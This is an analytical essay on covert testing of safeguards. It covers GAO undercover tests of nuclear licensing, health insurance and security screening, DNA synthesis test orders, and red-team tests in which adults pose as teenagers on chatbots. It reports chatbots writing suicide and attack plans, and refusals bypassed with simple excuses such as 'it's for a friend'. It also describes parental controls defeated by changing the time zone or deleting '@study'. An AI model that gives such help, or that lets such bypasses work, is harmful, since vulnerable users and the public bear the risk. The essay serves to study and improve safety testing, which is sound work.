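The NRC quickly suspended this kind of licensing after GAO's briefing. In 2008 it told examiners to stop presuming that unknown applicants were honest and to visit them before granting a licence. It also convened an independent panel, which found that GAO had known every step of the review in advance because the NRC had published its guidance. According to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008), the panel wanted the NRC to consider removing details that would help a malicious applicant.

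In 2015 GAO tried again with three companies, this time renting a space for each but leaving it empty. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that two regulators refused a licence. One could not verify the work history GAO had made up for the company's radiation safety officer. The other wanted to "see everything that is in place right before you go into business." The third regulator accepted the company's promises and handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

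GAO designed the test so that a careful visitor to the office would refuse approval. The one approval is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but the two refusals are rather weak evidence of safety, since a terrorist with some money could have furnished the office. Any covert test with a crude persona has the same limitation. If an AI company suspends an account whose owner openly announces a plan to build a bomb, the test doesn't show how the company would handle a user with a more plausible story.

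The regulator that failed had satisfactory ratings in every area of the NRC's ordinary reviews, while one of the two that refused GAO a licence had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. A regulator can therefore satisfy a review of its procedures and still issue a licence for an empty room, though three cases are too few to show that such reviews are useless. According to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the state that issued the licence later found that its official had not followed all of its procedures.

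In its most recent round of tests, GAO forged a licence instead of applying for one. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two US vendors each shipped a category 3 quantity of radioactive material to GAO's shell companies. An investigator inspected and refused each box at delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or the vendor.

| When GAO tested | Licence applications approved | US sellers who accepted an altered or forged licence |
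|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 of 2 (GAO withdrew the other) | 2 of 2 |
| 2015 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 2021–2022 | None made | 2 of 2 |

GAO also tried to import material, to see whether customs officers would spot a forged licence. One foreign vendor called the state regulator to check the licence. The regulator recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI, which contacted GAO. GAO then abandoned the purchase. No US rule required the vendor to check, and it lost a sale by doing so. GAO reports this attempt in an appendix about customs, so its headline result covers only the two sellers who shipped. An estimate of how often sellers catch a forgery should also include this vendor.

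Licensing probably got safer after 2007. The counts can't establish this, because one approval in three tests is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Better evidence is that both regulators that turned GAO down did so after the kind of visit that the NRC had made routine because of the first test.

Sales did not become safer, but the sellers in GAO's test were hardly to blame, because they did what the law allowed. Under rules last updated in 1978, a seller of a category 3 quantity of radioactive material may rely on a copy of the buyer's licence without checking with the regulator that it is genuine. More training can help when staff ignore a rule, as the state official did in 2015, but in this case the rule itself was the problem.

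### Told three times, and still open

In 2007 GAO recommended that the NRC look for ways to stop people counterfeiting licences. In 2009 the commissioners split two to two over whether to track category 3 material in a national database, so the proposal failed. After the second test, GAO recommended that sellers check every category 3 licence with the regulator. HSToday reports that the NRC's staff advised the commissioners against adopting the recommendations in GAO's report on that test.

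In 2022 GAO asked NRC to require the same check immediately. NRC officials said they could order it but did not see enough basis for an emergency order and preferred to write a new rule. In March 2024 the commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision on the draft rule. As of March 2026, nearly nineteen years after the first sellers accepted an altered licence, GAO had recorded no further action.

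GAO and the NRC disagree about how dangerous the radioactive material is. On the day GAO published its 2007 findings, NRC (2007) compared the radiation from the bomb GAO described to a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it still judges dirty bombs mainly by immediate deaths and radiation's direct health effects. GAO also counts panic, deaths during evacuations and cleanup costs. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, in which less than a category 3 quantity of caesium led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs.

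GAO's case for counting those costs seems stronger, since terrorists would presumably see closing a city centre for a year as a success. But more undercover purchases could not settle the argument, because they would show only that somebody with a forged licence can buy the material, which the NRC does not deny. The AI companies responded similarly to the chatbot test, asking whether a search engine would have found the same information. A regulator that wants a covert test to lead to a fix should get the organisation to agree beforehand which results would count as serious.

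### Fictitious patients

Under the Affordable Care Act, the US government subsidises private health insurance for people who qualify by income and other criteria. It can pay the subsidy directly to the insurer, so it can lose money on a fictitious enrollee who never receives medical care. GAO tested the system with fictitious applicants for the 2014, 2015 and 2016 plan years, and again for 2024 and 2025.

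GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results from the latest round. GAO invented 20 applicants, some applying online and others through an insurance agent or broker. In October 2024 it submitted applications for four of them, including some with Social Security numbers the government had never issued. The federal Marketplace approved all four. It asked some for supporting documents, received none and covered them anyway, at a total cost of about $2,350 a month. In one case, according to The Washington Times, the government approved an applicant's income based on documents GAO had never sent.

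GAO then sought 2025 coverage for all 20 people. The Marketplace approved 19 and later cancelled one for missing documents. The remaining 18 still had coverage in September 2025, and their subsidies totalled more than $10,000 a month. The 20 include the four people from 2024, so there were fewer than 24 independent tests across the two years.

The failure rate shows no sign of having fallen. GAO calls the new results "generally consistent" with those from 2014 to 2016, and in the 2016 round nearly all of its applicants kept their coverage after sending fictitious documents or no documents. A modest improvement is still possible, because 18 failures in 20 tests are compatible with a true failure rate of 68% to 99%.

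Stricter checks would also turn away some honest people. GAO found nearly 68,000 Social Security numbers that were each used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised coverage in 2024. Officials said they allow several enrolments on one number so that its real owner can still get insurance after identity theft or a typing error. That is a sensible reason to tolerate some duplicates, though it doesn't explain why the Marketplace insured people who never sent the documents it had asked for.

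The government has since removed 760,000 people from ACA plans and restored some of them, according to the headline of *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026). GAO's test could not have shown how many honest people would lose coverage in such a crackdown, because all of its applicants were fake. Similarly, a test of AI refusals that contains only dangerous requests cannot show whether a chatbot also refuses legitimate ones. A chatbot that refused every question about chemistry would pass, but it would be useless to a chemistry student. The tester therefore also needs a few personas with legitimate questions.

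### Guards and screeners

In 2009, GAO investigators carried bomb components past the guards at all ten high-security federal buildings they tried. Once inside, they assembled the device in a restroom and walked around with it. In 2024, GAO tested federal building guards again, with investigators trying to bring in a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. The guards missed the item in about half of the 27 tests.

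A fall from ten out of ten to about half is probably too large to be chance, but the guards may have had an easier test, because a baton is much easier to recognise on an X-ray screen than a bomb in pieces. GAO would have needed to repeat the test with bomb components to find out whether the guards had improved.

The airport results are harder to interpret because the government keeps most of them secret. Kutz could tell Congress only that GAO's investigators had carried prohibited explosive components through checkpoints at many airports, and that GAO had reported this in 2006. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The figure leaked from the classified findings of the department's inspector general, who ran the tests. The department reassigned the acting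 head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, and ordered new training for screeners.

The inspector general tested again in 2017. The public summary gave no failure rate, but ABC News reported that it was around 80%. If both leaks are right, the screeners improved somewhat in two years. Without the number of tests in 2017 or a list of what the testers carried, nobody outside the government can say whether the training caused the improvement.

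Airport screening is unusually hard to keep doing well. A screener can search bags for a whole career without finding a real bomb, but has to deal with queues every day. Training also wears off, and people leave. Boredom doesn't weaken a chatbot's safeguards, and a company can change them for every user on the same day. An AI company should therefore find it easier than an airport to make a fix last, and it has less excuse for failing the same test twice.

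Another reason agencies fail repeatedly is that the tester learns too. GAO used a postal address in 2007, rented premises in 2015 and had forged the licence by 2021, each time looking for a route that was still open. An agency could close one gap after every test and still fail for decades, without its failure rate reflecting the progress. To measure improvement, the tester has to repeat the old attempt exactly and report it separately from any new ones. It also has to make new attempts, because the organisation has had years to prepare for the old one.

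### The airport tip-off

The House committee questioned Kutz in 2007 because it suspected that the TSA had warned its own staff about covert tests. On 28 April 2006, an official at TSA headquarters had emailed airport security managers around the country that testers might be coming. The email described some of the testers' methods, including having a woman carry an identity card with someone else's photograph. The TSA recalled the email soon afterwards, and its head later denied that anyone had meant to help screeners cheat.

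Whatever the motive, a warning like this casts more doubt on passes than on failures. If a screener misses a weapon after reading that a tester is coming, the failure still counts, and if anything looks worse. But a screener who finds the weapon may have done so only because of the email. Suppose that screeners normally miss 80% of test items but only 20% after a warning, and that the warning reaches half of them. The testers would report a failure rate of 50%, and the TSA could announce a large improvement even though unwarned screeners still missed 80% of the items.

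Kutz told the committee that GAO's methods leave little to leak. Its investigators don't consult agency insiders, and the agency learns of the test only when it is over. But once a tester is caught, staff may warn each other, which could affect every later test. A tester who plans forty attempts on one company should therefore record their order and check whether the safeguards suddenly become stricter partway through. After the test, investigators could also ask for any internal messages about suspected test accounts.

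### The college report that GAO revised

Kutz told the committee that covert tests give Congress "irrefutable evidence" of how agencies perform under live conditions. Three years later GAO had to revise the results of one. In August 2010 it reported that its undercover applicants had heard deceptive or otherwise questionable statements at all 15 for-profit colleges they contacted, and that four had encouraged them to commit fraud. In November it issued a corrected version that changed or added context to some of the examples, and many of the changes made the recruiters look better. GAO stood by its overall conclusion, but the corrections gave the colleges' defenders good reason to question its other findings.

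The NRC tests were less prone to this kind of error because they produced a licence or a box of radioactive material, whereas a recruiter's sales talk needs interpretation. For example, a recruiter might mention a very high salary and add ten minutes later that few graduates earn it. An investigator who wrote down only the first remark would make him sound worse than he was.

Covert tests of chatbots partly share this problem. The software keeps an exact transcript, so nobody has to rely on an investigator's memory, but somebody still has to decide whether an answer was dangerous, and a short extract can mislead as easily as a note from a phone call. A tester could guard against this by having a colleague who did not take part check every quoted answer against the whole conversation. The tester could also give the company the transcript privately, which would have addressed Anthropic's complaint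 that it could not verify GAO's findings.

GAO later reorganised its investigators. GAO (2014) describes the successor unit, the Forensic Audits and Investigative Service, which combines criminal investigators with auditors and analysts. By then, an oversight board had to approve every investigative plan. Before any undercover operation, investigators also had to consult GAO's general counsel and its chief operating officer or a deputy.

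### Who watches the undercover money

An undercover investigator may order, pay for and collect something alone, using money that nobody can trace to the government. This helps keep a persona believable, but it also gives an employee an opportunity to steal. GAO Office of Inspector General's *Financial Management* (2014) examined how the undercover unit had handled its money, mainly in the 2012 fiscal year. The unit had received only a little over $50,000 for that year's investigations.

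The inspector general found no fraud or waste but a fair amount of carelessness. Ten charge card purchases required an approved plan, and investigators made five of them before getting approval. One investigator lent a card to someone who was not authorized to use it. The unit also spent nearly $4,000 from an expired budget and kept another $7,160 that it should have returned.

One investigation in the review followed up on the college report. GAO's undercover students had taken out nine student loans, and the unit properly used about $27,000 to pay them off. The remaining $2,385 stayed in a credit union account for more than a year.

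After the audit, the unit replaced its charge cards and changed its purchase form to include a link to the approved plan. A manager now had to certify the monthly statements. Anyone who sets up covert tests of AI companies will need similar controls, even though a chatbot subscription is cheap. If an investigator buys an account before anyone has approved the test, a company that dislikes the result can easily shift attention to the missing approval.

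### What a high failure rate leaves out

GAO says in its health insurance report that the results "cannot be generalized" to everyone who enrols, and in its 2016 report on radioactive materials it calls its choice of states "nongeneralizable". This is partly because the samples are small, but mainly because GAO looks for weak points. Even a thousand tests chosen the same way would not show how a programme performs on average.

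GAO has good reasons for what it chooses to test. In 2015 it picked states that issued many relevant licences and, in one case, a state with known weaknesses in its programme. In 2021 it ordered category 3 quantities because sellers of larger quantities had to verify the licence. Its investigators also try another route when the first one fails. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, the Federal Emergency Management Agency rejected the investigators' false online claims for disaster aid, so they registered by telephone and received several cheques, which they returned.

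Suppose a building has ten entrances. At nine of them the guards miss 2% of weapons, and at the tenth they miss 80%. A tester who has heard about the tenth entrance will go there and report a failure rate of about 80%. The average over all ten is just under 10%. Both figures are correct, but the 80% is more relevant to somebody worried about a planned attack, because an attacker can also find out about the tenth entrance. The average is more useful for judging the guards as a whole or comparing two buildings.

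A high failure rate is also little evidence of how common abuse is. GAO's insurance test estimates the chance that the Marketplace covers a fake applicant, which newspaper readers could easily mistake for the chance that a covered person is fake. If 1,000 people applied, ten of them invented, and the Marketplace approved every honest applicant and 90% of the invented ones, nine of the 999 people it covered would be fake, or 0.9%. If 500 of the 1,000 were invented, the covert test would still find a 90% failure rate, but 47% of the covered people would be fake.

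GAO therefore also searched the enrolment records, where it found the reused Social Security numbers and at least 160,000 applications for 2024 with changes that agents or brokers had probably made without permission. Such records can't prove that any particular enrolment was fraudulent, but they cover the whole programme rather than 20 invented patients. The equivalent records for chatbots are the companies' own logs of what people ask and what the models answer, which a covert tester cannot see.

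## Test orders to companies that sell synthetic DNA

Researchers and journalists have covertly tested sellers of synthetic DNA by placing orders with them. Of all covert tests, these are probably the most similar to a test of an AI company. A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends a company the sequence, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Almost all of these orders are harmless, but the same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus. Many sellers therefore compare orders with the genomes of dangerous organisms (sequence screening) and check who is buying (customer screening). They do this largely voluntarily and at their own expense.

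AI developers make a similar promise when they say that they suspend dangerous users and that their models refuse dangerous requests. In both industries, an outsider can check the promise by becoming a customer. The two industries are also directly linked. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) point out in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that developers of AI tools for biological design explicitly assume that better protections than today's will be in place.

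### A smallpox fragment in the post

The Guardian placed an early test order in 2006. James Randerson, the newspaper's science correspondent, first asked Drew Endy, a bioengineer then at MIT, about an investigation into mail-order DNA (emails between Randerson and Endy, 2006). Randerson then had VH Bio, a supplier in Gateshead, send a piece of the smallpox genome to a home address in London. According to BioEd Online's *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears*, VH Bio handled hundreds of orders a day and did not run this one through screening software.

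The fragment was 78 letters long. The Register's *UK paper buys smallpox online* (2006) pointed out that the whole genome has 185,000, so the Guardian had bought about 0.04% of it. An AFP report, Trend's *Deadly viruses can be assembled with purchases over the Internet* (2006), adds that the newspaper had ordered three small changes to make the fragment harmless. The order showed that VH Bio did not screen, but it provided very little evidence about whether anybody could make smallpox this way, which Edison and colleagues still consider extraordinarily difficult.

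### Thirty-eight orders for 1918 influenza

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, all at MIT, ran a much larger test. They tested screening as it stood in October 2023, according to an account reposted by UNMC, a medical university in Nebraska. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 companies. They also ordered fragments of the gene for ricin, a plant toxin, from some of these companies. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a nonprofit without a laboratory. Esvelt (2024) told the Senate in *Testimony of Professor Kevin M. Esvelt* that the FBI had approved the test.

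Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped DNA. Only one of those 36 asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It asked because it had recognised the ricin sequence, but it sent the influenza fragments without comment.

The 38 companies were not a random sample, and the test left out Chinese companies, which may have about 40% of the world market. If the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 82% to 99%. Membership of the industry's main screening group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, made no visible difference. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 12 of 13 members shipped, which implies that 24 of 25 non-members did too. But the two groups received different kinds of order, so these figures can't show which group screens better.

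The team disguised the orders lightly enough that a company following the US government's guidance would still have recognised them. This makes the result much more informative than if no existing safeguard could have passed, because the test would then have shown only the testers' skill.

In most cases where a company shipped the order, Edison and colleagues could not tell whether it had missed the sequence or had noticed it and sold it anyway. This matters because better software would help only the companies that missed the sequence.

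The team did not make the virus. To test whether the fragments would fit together, it ordered and assembled separate DNA that behaves identically in the laboratory but cannot produce viral proteins. The students did not attempt the harder step of turning assembled DNA into an infectious virus, so the Genetic Literacy Project's article is wrong to suggest they had shown they could do so.

The team's law enforcement contacts indicated that they would speak to each company. Several weeks after those conversations should have taken place, the team again ordered influenza fragments from eight US companies outside the consortium, this time without disguising the order. All eight shipped the fragments, and none verified the buyer's identity, asked for authorisation or reported the order. With eight failures in eight tests, the lower end of the confidence interval for the failure rate is 63%, and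 disguise cannot explain these failures. The repeat test also suggests that a private warning achieves little by itself, although the team had only an indication that the companies had been warned.

### What the companies had promised

Several consortium members told the team that they had spotted the sequences but shipped them because each fragment was legal and harmless on its own. The fragments were legal because the US rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers severe threats, did not cover them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, also concludes that the rules cover only whole genomes. The companies added that they cannot see what a customer orders elsewhere, and that a seller who delays a legal order to check on the customer will lose the sale to a less careful competitor.

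It is harder to say whether the customer was legitimate. A company that looked up the buyer's employer would have found a nonprofit, which is not suspicious in itself, and Esvelt told the Senate that nobody tells sellers which researchers and projects are legitimate. But this nonprofit had no laboratory in which to use the DNA, which seems a good enough reason to ask the buyer about the order, even if not to refuse it.

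In the consortium's founding announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, five companies with about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity agreed to screen both sequences and customers. If a member recognised the influenza sequence but shipped it to a stranger without a laboratory and asked no questions, it kept its promise to screen sequences but seems to have broken its promise to screen customers. Companies outside the consortium may have made no such promise, in which case the test did not show that they broke one. Anyone planning a covert test of an AI developer should therefore write down beforehand which published promise the test is meant to check.

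Edison and colleagues accept most of what the companies say and use it to argue for regulation. Better screening software won't solve the problem if a careful seller loses the customer by questioning a legal order. They want governments to regulate the fragments, let researchers register for them online, and check sellers with regular test orders, including orders across borders. The consortium had also asked Congress for regulation, according to Esvelt's testimony.

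Edison and colleagues also have some evidence that laws can lead companies to adopt screening when persuasion has failed. After it became widely known in 2024 that France regulates certain DNA fragments, more of the companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools. These companies had previously turned down even free ones. The paper gives no figures for the increase, so its size is hard to judge.

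### US rules up to late 2026

For most of this period, US screening policy was advisory. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* records that a federal advisory board reported on the synthesis of select agents in December 2006, six months after the Guardian's order. Government guidance in 2010 recommended screening but did not require it.

The first requirement was a condition of research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a White House framework of 29 April 2024, under which recipients of federal life sciences money had to buy from companies that followed its screening rules. Esvelt did not make the MIT results public until May, so the publicity cannot have prompted the framework. The companies mainly vouched for their own compliance, so the framework was another system of self-reports. An executive order in May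 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Federally funded researchers must buy from approved suppliers, which have to verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also red-team the suppliers and the screening services. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

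Very little of this is binding yet. The government is phasing in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Even then it will not cover privately funded buyers, and as of early December 2026 no federal law required companies to screen those buyers' orders. NIST's part also depends on funding. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Endy, now at Stanford, told Science that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he was unsure the money would arrive. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy applies only within the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about foreign companies, because they may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

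Two bills would go further. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a proposal by senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar to make every company selling to US customers screen its orders. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill, S. 3741, includes audits and "random adversarial testing", and a company that did badly could lose its approval after a grace period. These provisions would come close to a legal basis for covert test orders. The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them by early January 2027. NTI hopes that the next Congress will enact a combined version. Major US synthesis companies support a law covering the whole market, presumably because it would stop competitors from undercutting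 them by skipping the checks.

### NIST orders under its own name

NIST has already placed test orders, but without a persona. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes how in June 2025 it ordered DNA containing short viral sequences, including some from smallpox, to check diagnostic tests. The first company flagged the smallpox sequence and required further checks on NIST as a customer. NIST then sent the same order to other companies. It placed twelve orders in total, and the companies followed up on nine before supplying the DNA.

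Companies asked NIST, a famous government agency, far more questions than they asked MIT's tester, a stranger without a laboratory. They may be more alert to smallpox than to influenza, and their screening may have improved in the two years between the tests. NIST also hadn't disguised its sequences, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the eight companies in MIT's repeat test asked nothing about undisguised orders either.

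The other three orders are harder to interpret because NIST used its own name. Those companies may not have screened at all, or may have judged the sequences safe. They may also have spotted the problem and reasonably decided that NIST was a trustworthy customer. Ordering under a persona would have ruled out that last explanation.

Since August 2025, NIST has also offered companies a monthly exercise in which they label 1,000 sequences as suspicious or not. It grades 400 of the answers, half for dangerous sequences and half for harmless ones. By July 2026, the median score for catching the dangerous ones was about 97%. Even leaving aside the nearly three years between the tests, this is compatible with MIT's result, because the companies know NIST is testing them and the exercise ends once the software flags a sequence. In MIT's test, several companies recognised the sequence and shipped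 the orders anyway. Similarly, a system card that reports how often a filter detects dangerous requests doesn't show what the AI developer does after a detection.

### Design choices worth copying

The most useful idea in these tests is the harmless stand-in, which the safeguard should flag as dangerous but which can't hurt anyone. MIT tested the sellers with real but individually harmless fragments, and tested the assembly with look-alike DNA. GAO did something similar with radioactive material when its investigator refused the boxes at delivery.

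A safer stand-in also makes it easier for the seller to defend shipping it, as the DNA companies did. A regulator could prevent this by adding some harmless sequences to the list that screeners must flag. A company that shipped one could not then defend the sale by arguing that the sequence was safe.

If testers tell the police beforehand and a seller reports the order, officers don't waste days looking for a terrorist, and they can tell the tester that the safeguard worked. An AI company might likewise report a covert tester's account to the police without telling the user, and a tester with no police contact would wrongly record that as a failure. Telling the police may also reduce the tester's legal risk, though FBI approval doesn't settle every question of liability.

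MIT's team told the companies about its findings privately and waited more than 90 days before publishing, as is customary in software security. It also pointed them to a free screening system that could detect the orders.

Publishing the names of companies that fail raises the same difficulty as it did for GAO. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants 90% of sellers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic red-team tests, and it wants to keep attackers from easily finding out which sellers might let an order through. The new US policy conflicts somewhat with the second goal, because it includes a public list of approved suppliers, and an attacker can look for companies that aren't on it.

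Sentinel Bio also supported a series of tests that could fill the main gap in MIT's design. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a plan to vary both the customer and the sequence. For example, a company might receive the same worrying sequence from a well-known laboratory and from a stranger, each of whom also orders something harmless. Questioning the worrying sequence whoever sends it would show that the company's sequence screening works, while questioning everything the stranger orders would show that it is reacting to the customer. Testers could do the same with chatbots by sending identical requests from accounts with different histories.

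### When the answer is the hazard

The comparison with AI fails because a DNA tester can keep the fragments unassembled, whereas once a chatbot has written a workable attack plan, the tester and anyone else who gets the transcript have it.

Asking for something harmless doesn't solve this. DNA screening compares sequences, so a harmless look-alike can set it off, but a chatbot that explains how to make a harmless substance is working as it should. A developer could train its model to refuse questions about an invented substance that testers could then ask about. But the developer would have to know the topic in advance, so it could make sure the model always refused that topic even if the model still handled real dangers badly.

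Testers could instead ask only for dangerous information they already have from public sources, so that the answer tells them little new. The company would then reply that a search engine would have done just as well. Testers could also end the conversation as soon as the model clearly starts to help, but then they would not learn whether the finished plan would have worked. GAO let the chatbots finish, which gave it stronger evidence but also left it with four attack plans to keep secret.

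## Testers posing as teenagers on chatbots

Dangerous answers are less of a problem when the tester is an adult posing as a teenager. A plan for eating 500 calories a day could badly hurt a thirteen-year-old with an eating disorder, but not the adult researcher who receives it. Campaigners, journalists and one of the chatbot companies' competitors have run several tests of this kind.

### Three invented thirteen-year-olds

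For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against harmful content online, opened free ChatGPT accounts for three personas aged 13. Bridget was depressed, Sophie wanted to lose weight, and Brad hoped to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each persona had 20 scripted prompts and up to two hours. The researchers also accepted some of ChatGPT's suggestions for what to ask next. If ChatGPT refused a request, they tried a simple excuse, such as saying the question was for a friend.

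ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 scripted prompts. Within two minutes it advised Bridget on how to cut herself "safely", and after 65 minutes it wrote her a suicide plan. OpenAI threatens in its policies to act against accounts that break the rules, but it took no action against these three. It also let each persona sign up by typing a birth date, without asking for evidence of the parental permission its terms require. A few sign-ups are enough to establish that, since the form presumably works the same way for everyone.

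OpenAI replied that its work on the chatbot's responses was ongoing, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, an Associated Press report. The AP's journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned the user but then gave detailed plans. The Center recorded warnings separately, so an answer with a warning could still count as harmful, which seems right for a suicide plan but more debatable for a question about legal highs.

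### Where the 53% came from

The test's best-known figure, that 53% of ChatGPT's answers were harmful, came from OpenAI's API rather than the three accounts. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful. Vilcarino (2025), writing in Education Week, mistakenly attributed all 1,200 to the fake teenagers. The API received no birth date, and only one of the prompts gives an age, so the 53% measures how the model answers an unknown user, who might be a 30-year-old asking which prescription drugs are addictive or how strong a cocktail is.

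The 1,200 answers also contain much less information than the number suggests. For 24 of the 60 prompts, none of the 20 attempts produced a harmful answer. All 638 harmful answers therefore came from the other 36 prompts, which the researchers sent 720 times in total:

638 / 720 ≈ 89%

The model nearly always gave harmful answers to one group of prompts and never did to the other, so the overall rate depends mostly on how many of each kind the researchers wrote. Replacing ten of the 36 prompts in the first group with ten more like the 24 in the second would have lowered the rate to about 38% with no change in the model. The prompts range from requests for suicide methods to questions about whether steroids make you taller and which foods relieve stress.

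The Center wrote the prompts and graded the answers itself. A second researcher checked the grades, and a third helped settle disagreements. These checks catch careless mistakes but don't test whatever assumptions the researchers share about what counts as harmful.

The 45 out of 60 figure is more relevant to parents because it describes accounts with a child's birth date. On the API, only 36 of the same prompts produced at least one harmful answer, even though each was tried 20 times. The Center suspects that hidden instructions in the consumer product make the model more compliant. The conversations may also explain the difference, since the personas built up a history and kept asking after refusals.

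None of these figures measures the share of teenagers' chats that go wrong. The AP acknowledged that perhaps only a small subset of users talk to ChatGPT this way. That could still be many children, but only OpenAI has the logs to count them.

### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

The Center's next big test, with CNN, was about violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots in November and December 2025. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes conversations that began with grievances and distress, then gradually turned to practical planning. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700 responses in total, about 70 per chatbot.

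Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

This design is much better than GAO's for comparing companies, because every chatbot faced the same scenarios many times. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is fair. Responses within one conversation are not independent, so a gap of a few points between two chatbots means little, though the gap between Meta AI and Claude is far too wide to dismiss for that reason.

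GAO's investigators nevertheless got an attack plan from Claude a few months later. The results are compatible because the Center counted responses to fixed scenarios, while GAO's investigators improvised.

The Center also put obvious warning signs, such as racist remarks, into its personas' prompts so that the chatbots had something to detect. A failure is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, as it was with the empty office that GAO showed to nuclear regulators.

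### What an account adds to a test of the model

When researchers test a model directly, they send it a prompt and read the answer. A teenager's message to a chatbot goes through more steps. The company first decides whether the user is a child, using the birth date on the account or a prediction from the user's behaviour. That decision determines which hidden instructions and filters apply. If the conversation looks dangerous, the company's software may flag it, an employee may read it, and a parent may get an alert. Testers need an account to see the results of these steps, and even then they can't see which step failed.

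OpenAI announced a teen version of its chatbot on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that this version is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate app or model. A system card's score for the underlying model therefore can't show whether the teen version works.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) also audited the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, not only the underlying models. It describes safety as operating at three levels, the first being the safeguards inside the model.

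The Institute, which the advocacy group Common Sense Media launched in May 2026, found several faults that testers could discover only by using an account. Parents can set Quiet Hours, during which the ChatGPT app shuts down, but a teenager can get back in by changing the device's time zone. Parents can also set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor the student through an assignment. If the student deletes "@study" from the message box, ChatGPT completes the assignment instead.

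The most worrying of these faults is in age detection. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would predict users' ages and automatically give children the under-18 version. The Institute opened several accounts with a listed age of 19 and had testers behave like young adolescents on them. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. In some, they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

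Testing a few accounts over one week can't show how often age prediction works. OpenAI also uses signals such as account age, which a new test account can't imitate. But a user who has told the chatbot she is 13 should be about the easiest case to detect, so this failure is hard to excuse.

### Did the parents get a warning?

Parents who link their account to their teenager's are supposed to get an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk situation. To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute created more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each to a parent account. Its testers played four personas aged 13 to 17, who talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

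Four alerts did arrive during the Institute's longer tests, in which testers worked through hundreds of mental-health and other prompts on accounts for 13-year-olds.

| Accounts tested | Prompts | Prompts that psychiatrists thought called for crisis help | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linked account before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
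| One linked account after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2, each within the hour |
| More than a dozen new linked accounts | Conversations of up to an hour | All contained explicit disclosures | 0 |

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) takes its headline figure from the middle row. Two in 450 is the wrong rate to judge the alerts by, because a parent needs one email quickly, not 251. For the account in that row, one arrived within the hour for suicide and self-harm and another for disordered eating. The new accounts triggered no alerts at all, which is much worse for OpenAI if those tests were valid.

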